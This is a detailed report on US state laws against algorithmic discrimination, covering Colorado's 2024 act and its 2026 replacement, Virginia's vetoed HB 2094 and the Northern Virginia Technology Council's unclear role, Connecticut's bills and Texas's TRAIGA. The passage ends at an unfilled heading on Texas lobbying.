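# The Northern Virginia Technology Council and the industry campaign against state algorithmic discrimination laws

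## Colorado's 2024 law and its postponement

In 2024 and 2025, several US states considered bills that would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions. Trade associations opposed most of them. The Northern Virginia Technology Council (NVTC) is a regional trade association of technology companies and related employers in Virginia, where the governor vetoed one of these bills in March 2025.

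By then Colorado already had a law. Senators introduced Senate Bill 24-205 on 10 April 2024, the legislature passed it on 8 May, and Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May. The Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the final votes as 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. Companies were to comply from 1 February 2026, but the state never enforced the act, and a narrower statute replaces it on 1 January 2027. The companies and their associations objected to the duties in the 2024 version.

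### What the act covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of age, race, sex, disability, religion or another protected trait. Existing civil rights law still determined what was unlawful, and the act added a duty to look for violations in advance. The word "impact" extended the definition to disparate impact, where a neutral rule produces worse outcomes for a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. The definition excluded a company's own testing for bias, as well as the use of a system to widen an applicant pool for diversity or to redress past discrimination. The exception for diversity and redress later came up in court.

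The duties applied to consequential decisions, meaning those with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. A high-risk AI system was one that made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it. An AI output counted as a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. This low bar covered résumé-scoring software even if a recruiter read every résumé, as long as the score could change who got an interview. Spreadsheets, spam filters, calculators and similar tools fell outside the definition unless someone used them to make a consequential decision or as a substantial factor in one.

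The law defined a developer as a company doing business in Colorado that built an AI system or intentionally and substantially modified one. It defined a deployer as a company doing business in the state that used a high-risk system.

### One hiring tool under the 2024 act

If an employer with 400 staff buys software that scores and sorts job applicants for its recruiters, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer.

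The vendor would have owed applicants reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible party would take, against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination from the intended and contracted uses of its product. It had to give customers documentation that described the tool's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, summarized the kinds of data behind it, disclosed its known limitations, and explained how the vendor had tested it for performance and bias before the sale. As far as feasible, it also had to give the employer what it would need for an impact assessment. On its website, the vendor had to list the types of high-risk system it sold and describe how it managed the discrimination risks. If its own testing or a credible report from a customer showed that the tool had discriminated, the vendor had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it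 knew of. It could withhold trade secrets from all of these disclosures.

The employer's list was longer. It owed reasonable care too, and it needed a written risk management program that set out the principles, processes and staff it would use to find and reduce discrimination risks. The yardstick for that program was a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with allowance for the employer's size. The employer also had to complete an impact assessment when it put the tool into use, repeat it at least once a year, and redo it within 90 days after any substantial modification became available. The assessment had to cover:

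- the tool's purpose and benefits
- any foreseeable discrimination risk and the steps taken against it
- the data going in and the outputs coming out
- the performance measures and known limitations
- the monitoring after deployment

The employer also had to check every year that the tool was not discriminating, and report to the attorney general within 90 days if it found that the tool had discriminated.

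The law would also have required the employer to tell each applicant in plain language, before the decision, that the tool would play a part, what it was for and how it worked. A rejected applicant would have been entitled to the principal reasons, including how and how much the ranking contributed, what type of data it used and where the data came from. The applicant could also have corrected wrong personal data and appealed, with human review if technically feasible.

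"Reasonable care" is an open-ended standard, and the drafters softened it with a presumption. If a vendor or employer had met its listed duties and followed any rules the attorney general issued, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The presumption applied only in the attorney general's suits, so it did not help an employer against an applicant who sued under ordinary civil rights law. A company could also defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review while otherwise following a recognized risk framework.

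Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and it gave individuals no right to sue. Each violation counted as a deceptive trade practice and carried a civil penalty of $20,000, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

The law's exemptions were fairly generous. An employer with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement, provided it did not train the tool on its own data, used it as the vendor intended and passed on the vendor's assessment. It still had to use reasonable care, give notice and offer an appeal. Insurers already subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurance algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks whose examiners applied guidance at least as strict as the law. Systems approved by a federal agency were exempt. Some federal contract work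 was also exempt, unless the system made hiring or housing decisions.

### Objections, replies and a five-month delay

The governor was among the act's first critics, so companies that wanted changes did not have to win over his office. In a letter to the legislature, quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Posts tagged SB 24-205*, he called Colorado "among the first in the country" to attempt regulation of the industry on such a scale. NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* quotes another passage, in which he wrote that he was "concerned about the impact this law may have on an industry" he credited with important advances in the state.

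Polis and the technology industry had been calling for a revision of the act since he signed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). BSA (2024), a national trade association of business software companies, produced a marked-up copy dated 18 December 2024, well over a year before the act's duties were due to start. The legislature keeps the copy on its website.

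Cost was the broadest objection. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes concerns about significant costs for any company with employees or customers in Colorado, and reports that many in the technology industry said the act would drive companies away from the state. An employer that hired one of a thousand applicants could have had to provide 999 explanations and as many rights of appeal. But the act reduced some of this burden by letting one impact assessment cover a set of comparable systems, allowing assessments done for other laws to count, and exempting small employers from the heaviest paperwork. It is unknown whether companies would have left, because the duties were never put into practice.

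The complaint about vague duties was stronger. The presumption was supposed to protect companies that met certain conditions, including compliance with the attorney general's rules, but no rules existed. As late as April 2026, Attorney General Phil Weiser told a federal court, in a joint motion quoted by StateScoop (2026), that he did not intend to write any until the legislative session ended. Businesses preparing for the start date therefore could not know what the state would require beyond the duties listed in the statute. Weiser had also called the law "really problematic," according to a complaint, cited by JURIST, from a company suing him.

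Developer liability was harder to settle because companies disagreed with each other as well as with consumer groups. A vendor cannot see how each customer uses its ranking tool, and an employer usually cannot see how the tool calculates a score. The 2024 act imposed a duty of care on both but did not specify how to divide liability between them if a rejected applicant won a discrimination case. Representative Brianna Titone, one of the act's sponsors, told Bloomberg Government in April 2026 that a rewrite would probably have to specify who was liable under existing civil rights law.

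Supporters argued mainly from the position of the people affected by the decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, described the stakes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) as access to jobs, health care, education, housing and other necessities. On the sponsors' side, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024) called the act's standards of transparency and accountability reasonable. An applicant whom the software ranks 300th never learns of the ranking and cannot compare it with anyone else's. Civil rights law already forbids the discrimination, but somebody has to notice it before the law can be enforced, and the vendor and the employer hold the data. That supports some duty to test and disclose, but it does not settle how much paperwork the duty should involve,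 which is where the cost objection is strongest.

In May 2025 Polis, Weiser, US Senator Michael Bennet, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver asked the legislature to delay the act until January 2027. Attempts to amend the law in the 2025 regular session failed, as EPIC noted. In a special session in August, lawmakers passed SB25B-004, which moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and left the act largely intact, according to a later update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024).

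### The lawsuit and the replacement

The act collapsed in the spring of 2026 under pressure from two sides. On 17 March, a working group that Polis had set up published a replacement framework. It would bring the law closer to California's privacy rules on automated decisions, give companies 90 days to cure a violation and take effect in January 2027, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). It would also drop bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and rely mainly on notices to consumers. The governor's office said that both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported the framework.

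On 9 April, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department joined the case in support. HR Dive lists the grounds as free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI and the department argued that the act forced developers to build the state's views on diversity into their products, and pointed out that it expressly allowed companies to use algorithmic tools to promote diversity.

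No court has ruled on those claims. In late April xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might replace the law, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on 27 April. Under the order the state cannot investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after a decision on a preliminary injunction. The state had agreed not to enforce its own statute, although headlines said that a judge had blocked it. A Justice Department official was gloating when he wrote that "Colorado immediately caved," in a post that NTD quoted, but he was closer to what had happened than the headlines were.

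The replacement bill, SB 26-189, came before the legislature on 1 May and passed on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026). Polis signed it two days later. Robert Rodriguez was its lead Senate sponsor, as he had been for the 2024 act.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a change that DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) also singled out. It covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. For the employer with the ranking tool, the two statutes compare like this:

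| | 2024 act | SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Vendor and employer | No such duty |
| Vendor's documentation | Uses, data, limitations, bias testing | Uses, data, limitations, instructions for use and human review |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Employer | No such duty |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to each applicant where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
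| After a rejection | Principal reasons, the tool's contribution, data types and sources | Within 30 days, the tool's role in the decision; details of the data on request |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No such duty |
| Chance to fix a violation before a suit | Only a defense for self-discovered violations | 60 days where a cure is possible, until 2030; not guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations |

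The new threshold is somewhat higher. An output must now be more than a minimal factor and must actually affect the outcome, whereas under the 2024 law it was enough that the output could alter it. A ranking tool will normally still qualify, since the definition lists ranking and scoring among the ways an output can affect an outcome.

Not every change favors business. The exemption for employers with fewer than 50 staff is gone, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that Colorado's duties now apply to organizations of any size. The human reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the tool, and consider the relevant evidence rather than simply default to the tool's output. The legislature gave developers part of what they wanted on liability. If a rejected applicant wins a case under state anti-discrimination law, the court divides fault between vendor and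 employer, and the vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, marketed or contracted for. But the statute voids contract clauses that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination onto the other. A vendor that sells a biased tool for ranking applicants can therefore still be held liable.

Read literally, SB 26-189 leaves the 2024 act's duties formally on the books for the second half of 2026. Apart from some provisions such as the rulemaking mandates, it takes effect only on 1 January 2027, and it contains no clause that moves the old start date of 30 June 2026. Morrison Foerster nonetheless told clients in *Colorado Hits Reset AI Regulation* (2026) that the 2024 act "will not take effect," and most accounts agree. The gap made little practical difference. Only Weiser could sue under the old act, and he confirmed that he would not enforce it that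 summer, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reported. The court order also shielded companies in the meantime.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave the new law's start date as January but noted that xAI's suit might delay it. The April order gave xAI 28 days to file a new motion, but accounts differ on when that period begins. Bloomberg Government reports that it runs from either final rules or replacement legislation, while Squire Patton Boggs seems to tie it to final rules alone. If Squire Patton Boggs is right, xAI could be back in court just as the new duties begin.

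Lobbying has meanwhile moved to those rules. Weiser's department published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October, where technology, banking and other business groups pressed for changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or failing that a grace period or staged dates, in a letter by Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. It also asked for a published estimate of compliance costs and a narrower test of when a tool materially influences a decision. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and the Chamber replied, fairly, that a policy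 statement does not bind anyone later. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed comments the same day asking for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt the rules on notices, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin.

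## Virginia's 2025 bill, its veto and the role of the Northern Virginia Technology Council

Virginia nearly became the second state, after Colorado, to enact a law against algorithmic discrimination. Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat from Manassas, introduced House Bill 2094 on 7 January 2025. The legislature passed it six weeks later, a year before Colorado's act was due to take effect. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March.

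Nineteen other states had passed data privacy laws, most of them based on an industry-approved framework that Virginia enacted in 2021, according to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025). HB 2094 could have similarly become a model for states seeking a lighter alternative to Colorado's act.

### The hiring tool under HB 2094

The bill kept Colorado's basic design, including a duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and enforcement by the attorney general alone. But its definitions were much narrower, as an unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025) shows.

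Colorado's law covered a hiring tool if its score could change who got an interview. Virginia's bill also required the score to be the "principal basis" of the decision, meaning that the employer used it without human involvement or without meaningful consideration by a human. If recruiters read the résumés and weighed the score along with other information, neither the vendor nor the employer would have had any duties under the bill. The tool would probably have been covered if the employer automatically rejected everyone ranked below 100th without anyone opening their files.

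The bill treated a system as high-risk only if it was "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one, and it excluded systems intended for a "preparatory task" before an assessment. A vendor could still have argued that its ranking only prepared for a recruiter's assessment. The bill also protected only "consumers," a term that excluded people acting in an employment context, although its list of consequential decisions included access to employment. A court would probably have counted job applicants as consumers, because including employment on the list would otherwise have had almost no effect, but an employer could have disputed this.

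Even applicants the bill protected would have had fewer rights than in Colorado. Employers would have had to give reasons, allow corrections and offer an appeal only if the rejection relied on personal data that the applicant had not supplied directly. Someone rejected based only on a résumé and an application form would not have been entitled to any of these.

The bill's exemptions were also broad. It excluded 19 kinds of technology, including chatbots whose usage policy banned discriminatory content, and exempted insurers under state supervision, telehealth providers and many uses of AI in health care. Compared with Colorado's law, it left out decisions about essential government services and added decisions about parole, probation, pardons and marital status. But the bill did not count governments as "persons," so a parole board that used such software would have had no duties under it.

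Before suing, the attorney general had to discuss with the company whether it could fix the violation. The attorney general could then choose to allow 45 days for a fix, based on factors such as the number of violations and the likelihood of injury to the public. An ordinary violation carried a penalty of up to $1,000 plus legal costs, and a willful one between $1,000 and $10,000, compared with $20,000 in Colorado.

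The bill was stricter than Colorado's act in a few places. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon noted in *Virginia’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line* that the bill had no exemption for small businesses and required impact assessments to examine whether a system was valid and reliable. But an employer would have had to repeat the assessment only before using a significant update, not every year.

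### Passage and the case for the bill

The House passed HB 2094 on 4 February and the Senate passed it on 19 February, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025). The Senate vote was 21 to 19. The House then agreed to the Senate's amendments by 51 to 47. Pluribus News reported that the votes fell along party lines.

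Maldonado told a committee on 12 February that she had worked on the bill with dozens of interested parties for more than a year, and that each had got some, but not all, of what it wanted. The compromises persuaded some companies to support the bill, so business opposition was not unanimous, at least by the end. Representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the committee that they supported the amended version, as Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*.

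Youngkin had already issued an executive order on AI and appointed a task force, but she argued for a statute partly because she wanted requirements that "don't expire depending on who's in office," according to the Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025). The order also applied to state agencies and their suppliers, so it would not have covered a private employer ranking applicants.

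The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure by AI developers, supported the bill, and its co-founder Jai Jaisimha testified for it. In *Victory in Virginia* (2025), the coalition praised a clause that let companies reuse assessments they had completed under comparable laws elsewhere. Its policy analyst Adam Cappio thought the bill's reference to recognized risk frameworks made clear to companies what compliance required. He thought the bill might put too much of the work on deployers but considered their duties reasonable in practice.

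### Objections from business groups and think tanks

Opponents had organized by the first House hearing. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 01/27/2025 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2025) includes comments on HB 2094 from the Electronic Transactions Association, which represents the payments industry, and from BSA, TechNet and the R Street Institute. The payments group wanted financial services removed from the list of consequential decisions. It argued that lenders were already subject to federal and state law and that the wording could cover harmless uses such as sorting expenses for tax. TechNet, a national association of technology companies, filed written remarks, but the published entry does not give its position.

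Another commenter, Stefan Padfield of the conservative Free Enterprise Project, which campaigns against corporate diversity programs, objected instead to the clause that allowed companies to widen an applicant pool for diversity. xAI and the Justice Department made a version of that argument against Colorado's act fifteen months later.

In January, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called Maldonado's goal laudable but requested more time and urged a subcommittee not to pass the bill as drafted (*HB 2094 US Chamber 1 27 24*, 2025). On the day of the Senate vote, it asked Youngkin to veto the bill (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). Jordan Crenshaw, who later wrote the Chamber's comments on Colorado's rules, argued that lawmakers had not analyzed how the bill overlapped with existing law, such as the Virginia Human Rights Act, and had given small businesses no explicit relief.

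The complaint about small businesses was accurate. The letter also cited a Chamber survey in which 98% of small businesses used some AI-enabled tool, but that figure is weak evidence of the bill's reach. Most such tools do not decide who gets a job or a loan, and those that do would have fallen outside the bill if a person gave their output meaningful consideration.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote to the governor a day later. Its letter argued that Virginia's civil rights and consumer laws could already deal with biased AI, that the bill treated innovators as guilty until proven innocent, and that it could encourage frivolous lawsuits (R Street Institute, 2025). The last point is weak because the bill stated that it created no private right to sue. However, a rejected applicant might have tried to use a company's impact assessment as evidence in an ordinary discrimination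 case.

R Street also said the bill copied the European Union's approach to AI, and NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, said the same in its own veto letter. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested that claim in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next*. It found that the bill was about 6,000 words long, compared with almost 90,000 for the EU's AI Act, and that its largest fine was $10,000, compared with €15 million for breaches of the EU's high-risk duties. The drafters did borrow from the EU, but some of what they borrowed helped business. The bill's four exclusions from the high-risk category, including the one for preparatory tasks, match the EU's list.

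ALEC Action (2025), the advocacy arm of a national network of conservative state legislators, objected to broad definitions, including that of "consequential decision". CSIS partly agreed. It thought the definition of an AI system could cover fairly simple software that the EU act might leave out, and it worried that schools and small companies would have more duties than the technology firms that supplied them.

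### The cost estimates

Adam Kovacevich, founder of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition unrelated to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wrote in Cardinal News that compliance could cost Virginia's "AI stakeholders" $290 million and that the bill could turn the state "from an AI hub into a ghost town." CIO Dive dates the analysis behind the $290 million figure to February 2025.

Neither article explains how Chamber of Progress calculated the $290 million figure, including how many companies it counted, what it assumed each would spend, and whether the total was a first-year cost or covered several years. Kovacevich valued Virginia's whole AI sector at $1.71 billion, so the estimate is about 17% of that, which seems high for a bill that exempted so much. He also wrote that each model update would trigger further costs, but the bill required a new assessment only for a significant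 update to a high-risk system.

After the veto, the National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) gave a second figure, putting the cost to developers at "nearly $30 million" and crediting unnamed industry analysts. Another article published there on the same day, *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), gave the same amount with no source, directly after describing the governor's message. Youngkin's veto statement contains no cost figure, though a reader of that article could easily conclude that the number was his.

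A misplaced decimal point would explain the difference, since $29 million is a tenth of $290 million, but that is a guess. Nobody appears to have published a correction. Neither figure is good evidence of what compliance would have cost.

The cost to the state is better documented. According to a fiscal estimate from the Virginia Legislative Information System, the attorney general's office would need three more staff, at $425,475 a year starting in fiscal year 2027.

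### Consumer groups that opposed the bill

EPIC, which had argued that Colorado's law was important, opposed Virginia's bill as too weak. In its *VA letter on HB 2094* (2025), sent to state senators three days before their vote, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America asked them to reject the bill unless they closed gaps in the definitions of "high-risk" and "substantial factor," covered workers, removed the presumptions that shielded companies, and let injured people sue. The two groups also objected to a clause that allowed a company to refuse an appeal that was not in the consumer's "best interest."

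Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, similarly told Pluribus News that the bill's shortcomings "would have allowed many companies to evade the law in practice." In the hiring example, an employer could have avoided every duty by having a recruiter give the rankings real consideration. Applicants would then have had a human decision-maker, which has some value, but a recruiter who looks at one ranking at a time cannot see that the software marks down a whole group, and no one would have had to test for it.

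These groups and the trade associations both wanted a veto, but for opposite reasons. EPIC said in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that it was "pleased" by the veto and hoped to work on a stronger bill the following year. Maldonado's bill therefore went to the governor without the support of two of the most prominent consumer organizations in the debate.

### The veto and how observers read it

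Youngkin gave the same reasons as the business groups. The Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025) states that existing laws already covered discrimination, privacy and data use, that a rigid framework could not keep up with a fast-moving industry, and that the burden would fall hardest on startups without compliance departments. It does not mention the loopholes. Its warning about "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off" closely resembles a line from a speech by Vice President JD Vance that R Street had quoted in its letter.

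The overlap does not prove that the letters persuaded the governor. He was a Republican, and his party's president had made lighter AI regulation a priority in January, so he might have vetoed the bill without hearing from anyone. He could instead have returned it with amendments (Andrews, 2025, *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*). Overriding the veto would have taken a two-thirds vote in both chambers, far more support than the bill ever had, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April.

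Most observers saw the veto as part of a national turn against regulation. CIO Dive called it the latest sign of a push to minimize oversight, and Pluribus News connected it to a Texas Republican's decision earlier that month to abandon a Colorado-style bill. CSIS attributed the veto to the Trump administration's influence and to "the state's Republican majority." The second reason is wrong, because Democrats controlled the legislature that had just passed the bill.

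BSA (2025) reacted more mildly than most. It thanked the governor for his careful consideration and saw growing caution about AI rules in both parties, but it also said HB 2094 had "focused on the right set of issues." Business software companies sell to employers, banks and hospitals that want assurance about what they buy, so a moderate law like this was not necessarily bad for them.

Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Pluribus News that he did not think "the sands are shifting" and said industry had tried to give that impression. He blamed the bills' failures that year on short legislative sessions and budget crises, said nobody had expected strong regulation from states like Texas, and pointed to bills still alive in California, Massachusetts and New York.

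He was right that one governor's veto could not establish a trend, especially since consumer groups had welcomed it. His confidence looks less justified after May 2026, when Colorado's Democratic legislature and governor dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination from their own state's law.

Before the veto, Maldonado had promised to try again. By the 2026 session Virginia had a Democratic governor, Abigail Spanberger, but Maldonado's new proposal was narrower and concerned health care. Spanberger set up a task force and wrote to Congress in September 2026.

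### What NVTC is known to have done

NVTC has more than 500 members, from startups to Fortune 100 companies, along with universities and nonprofits. Jennifer Taylor is its president and chief executive, and in March 2026 its board chair was Greg Baroni, the founder of Attain Enterprises. In its policy agenda, NVTC calls for low taxes, minimal regulation, more technology workers and better infrastructure, and asks Virginia to avoid "negative signals" that might drive companies away. The three policy contacts it lists are government affairs staff at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

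No NVTC statement, letter or testimony on HB 2094 has been found, though a group with that agenda might well have disliked the bill. The Washington Examiner's account of the veto campaign names Chamber of Progress, R Street and the U.S. Chamber, but not NVTC. The House comments do not name NVTC either, although one comment is unsigned. A policy update from NVTC (2025), issued some weeks after the veto, covers state budget cuts, the coming elections and Taylor's seat on a state blockchain subcommittee, but does not mention the bill.

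The public evidence does not show that NVTC played a part in the veto, but it does not rule that out. NVTC's lobbyists could have spoken privately to senators or the governor's staff, and lobbying disclosures or Senate hearing records might show that they did. The actions of groups with similar names or members, such as Chamber of Progress, the Virginia Chamber of Commerce or the Richmond technology council rvatech, are not evidence of what NVTC did.

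NVTC has lobbied openly on other matters. In March 2026 the state Senate proposed a budget that would end the sales tax exemption for data center equipment on 1 January 2027, eight years early. NVTC (2026) responded with a press release in which Taylor and Baroni warned of damage to Virginia's reputation for stable policy. It cited a report, produced by the consultancy Mangum Economics and published by NVTC, that credited data centers with nearly $40 billion in economic activity and more than 112,000 jobs in the state. Those totals overstate what was at risk because they cover the whole industry, not just the part that depends on the exemption. NVTC also said that studies by the legislature's audit commission and the state tax department confirmed that the exemption brought Virginia a net benefit.

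## Connecticut's stalled bill and the Texas rewrite

State senator James Maroney of Milford got versions of Senate Bill 2, Connecticut's algorithmic discrimination bill, through the Senate in 2024 and 2025. Both times, the bill stalled in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and House Speaker Matt Ritter declined to call a vote, CT Mirror (2025) reported. All three men are Democrats. In Texas, the Republican sponsor of a Colorado-style bill abandoned it and filed a much lighter one, which became law.

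### Connecticut's SB 2

Maroney's first AI bill, in 2023, covered only the state government and required it to disclose its use of AI. It passed easily and Lamont signed it. SB 2 applied to private companies. In its letter against Virginia's bill, ALEC Action grouped the measure "rejected in Connecticut" with Colorado's law because both put a duty of care on developers and deployers.

The 2025 version originally required annual impact assessments and imposed a duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination. Last-minute amendments meant to win Lamont's support weakened both provisions. CT Mirror describes the amended bill, which the House never took up, as requiring companies to disclose their use of AI. An applicant ranked by software might still have learned that it was used, but would have had less assurance that anyone had checked it for bias.

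The concessions did not work, probably because they addressed the wrong objection. In 2024 Lamont's office had called AI "a fast-moving space" and said that the state should not "stymie innovation." In 2025 his chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, called legislation "too early" and said that a state with 1% of the US population should not be among the first to regulate. He objected to Connecticut acting at all, so lighter duties were unlikely to satisfy him. His point about size has some force, since a small state has little leverage over national companies. But Texas, a far larger state, was cutting back its own bill that spring, and if large states also hold back, no state will be the first to regulate.

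Some legislators shared his doubts. In the Judiciary Committee, two Republicans, John Kissel and Paul Cicarella, and a Democrat, Melissa Osborne, spoke against the bill. Kissel also cited the Trump administration's support for AI as a reason to wait. SB 1484, a separate proposal to prevent algorithmic discrimination against employees, cleared that committee but did not advance further.

No record has turned up of which trade associations or companies lobbied on SB 2, or what changes they wanted. Lamont's fear that regulation would drive businesses away matches what industry groups argued in Colorado and Virginia, but governors often worry about losing employers even when no one lobbies them.

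### The 2026 agreement

Lamont and Maroney reached a deal in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. The legislature passed the resulting bill, SB 5, on 1 May. Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026) gives the votes as 32 to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House. Lamont signed it as Public Act 26-15, according to his office's 2 June announcement, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). Much of the act concerns other matters, including children's use of social media, companion chatbots and AI training for workers.

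The part of Connecticut's enacted law closest to SB 2 covers only employment. *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) explains that an employer must tell applicants before it uses software that will be a substantial factor in a hiring decision. If the software contributes to a rejection, the employer must give the main reasons, the software's role, and the type and source of the data, and must let the applicant examine and correct personal data. Applicants cannot appeal. The software vendor must give the employer the information it needs to comply.

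Connecticut's threshold is as low as the one in Colorado's 2024 act, which used a "substantial factor" test. Colorado's legislature abandoned that test eleven days after Connecticut adopted it. But Connecticut's act requires no risk assessment and does not use the phrase "algorithmic discrimination." Marmor and colleagues point out that the phrase had drawn legal opposition elsewhere, including the challenge to Colorado's law, but they do not say that Connecticut's drafters left it out for that reason.

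Lamont said the act "strikes a good balance" between protecting people and promoting innovation. Maroney said it "shields residents from potential bias in the hiring process," which overstates the protection. The act brings automated tools within the state's existing ban on employment discrimination, which should make it harder for an employer to blame the software, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether a ranking tool gives lower scores to members of a protected group.

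Only the attorney general can enforce the hiring rules, and must first give the employer 60 days to fix a violation. The rules apply to systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027, so nobody has had to follow them yet.

### The first Texas bill

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, consulted widely before filing House Bill 1709 on 23 December 2024. Government Technology's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft* reported that his 2024 draft adopted suggestions from a request for information, including one to regulate only high-risk systems. Texas Scorecard quotes him calling the bill "a proactive approach" to AI's challenges and opportunities.

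Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* followed Colorado's law closely and went further in places. It would have required distributors, as well as developers and deployers, to use reasonable care. Deployers would have had to suspend a system immediately if they had reason to think it broke the rules, and social media platforms would have had to make advertisers agree not to expose users to discriminatory AI systems.

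But its threshold was narrower than Colorado's. An AI output was a substantial factor only if it was likely to alter the decision and outweighed every other factor. The bill would not have covered a tool that ranked applicants if the recruiter gave more weight to the résumé than to the ranking. Like Virginia's bill, it also defined "consumer" in a way that left unclear whether job applicants were covered.

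### What replaced it

On 14 March 2025 Capriglione filed a replacement, House Bill 149. Both bills were called the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, though the name now usually refers to the second. The enacted text, in the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, compares with the first bill like this:

| | HB 1709, as filed | HB 149, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers, distributors and deployers | No such duty |
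| Discrimination ban | Through the duty of care | Only systems developed or deployed with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial changes | No such duty |
| Risk management policy | Developers and deployers | No such duty |
| Notice that AI is in use | Companies with high-risk systems | Government agencies and health care providers |
| Explanation and appeal | For decisions that harm health, safety or fundamental rights | None |
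| Report of discovered discrimination | To the state and the people affected | No such duty |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Fine for a fixable violation left unfixed | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| State AI council | Could make rules | Advisory only |

Most of the new prohibitions depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy a system with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime, or with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights. State and local agencies also may not use AI to give people a "social score" that leads to unjustified treatment, or to identify people from biometric data without consent where that would violate their rights.

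Both bills included a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets companies test products while the state waives some of its rules. Under the final act a company can stay in the program for 36 months and must report every quarter, but the state cannot waive the act's own prohibitions. ALEC Action recommended a similar program in a February 2025 letter to Youngkin as an alternative to Virginia's bill. Capriglione had put one in HB 1709 two months earlier, so he did not get the idea from the letter.

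Capriglione filed HB 149 ten days before Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill, so the veto cannot have caused the Texas rewrite. Both men may have been responding to the change of administration in Washington.

### Who lobbied in Texas

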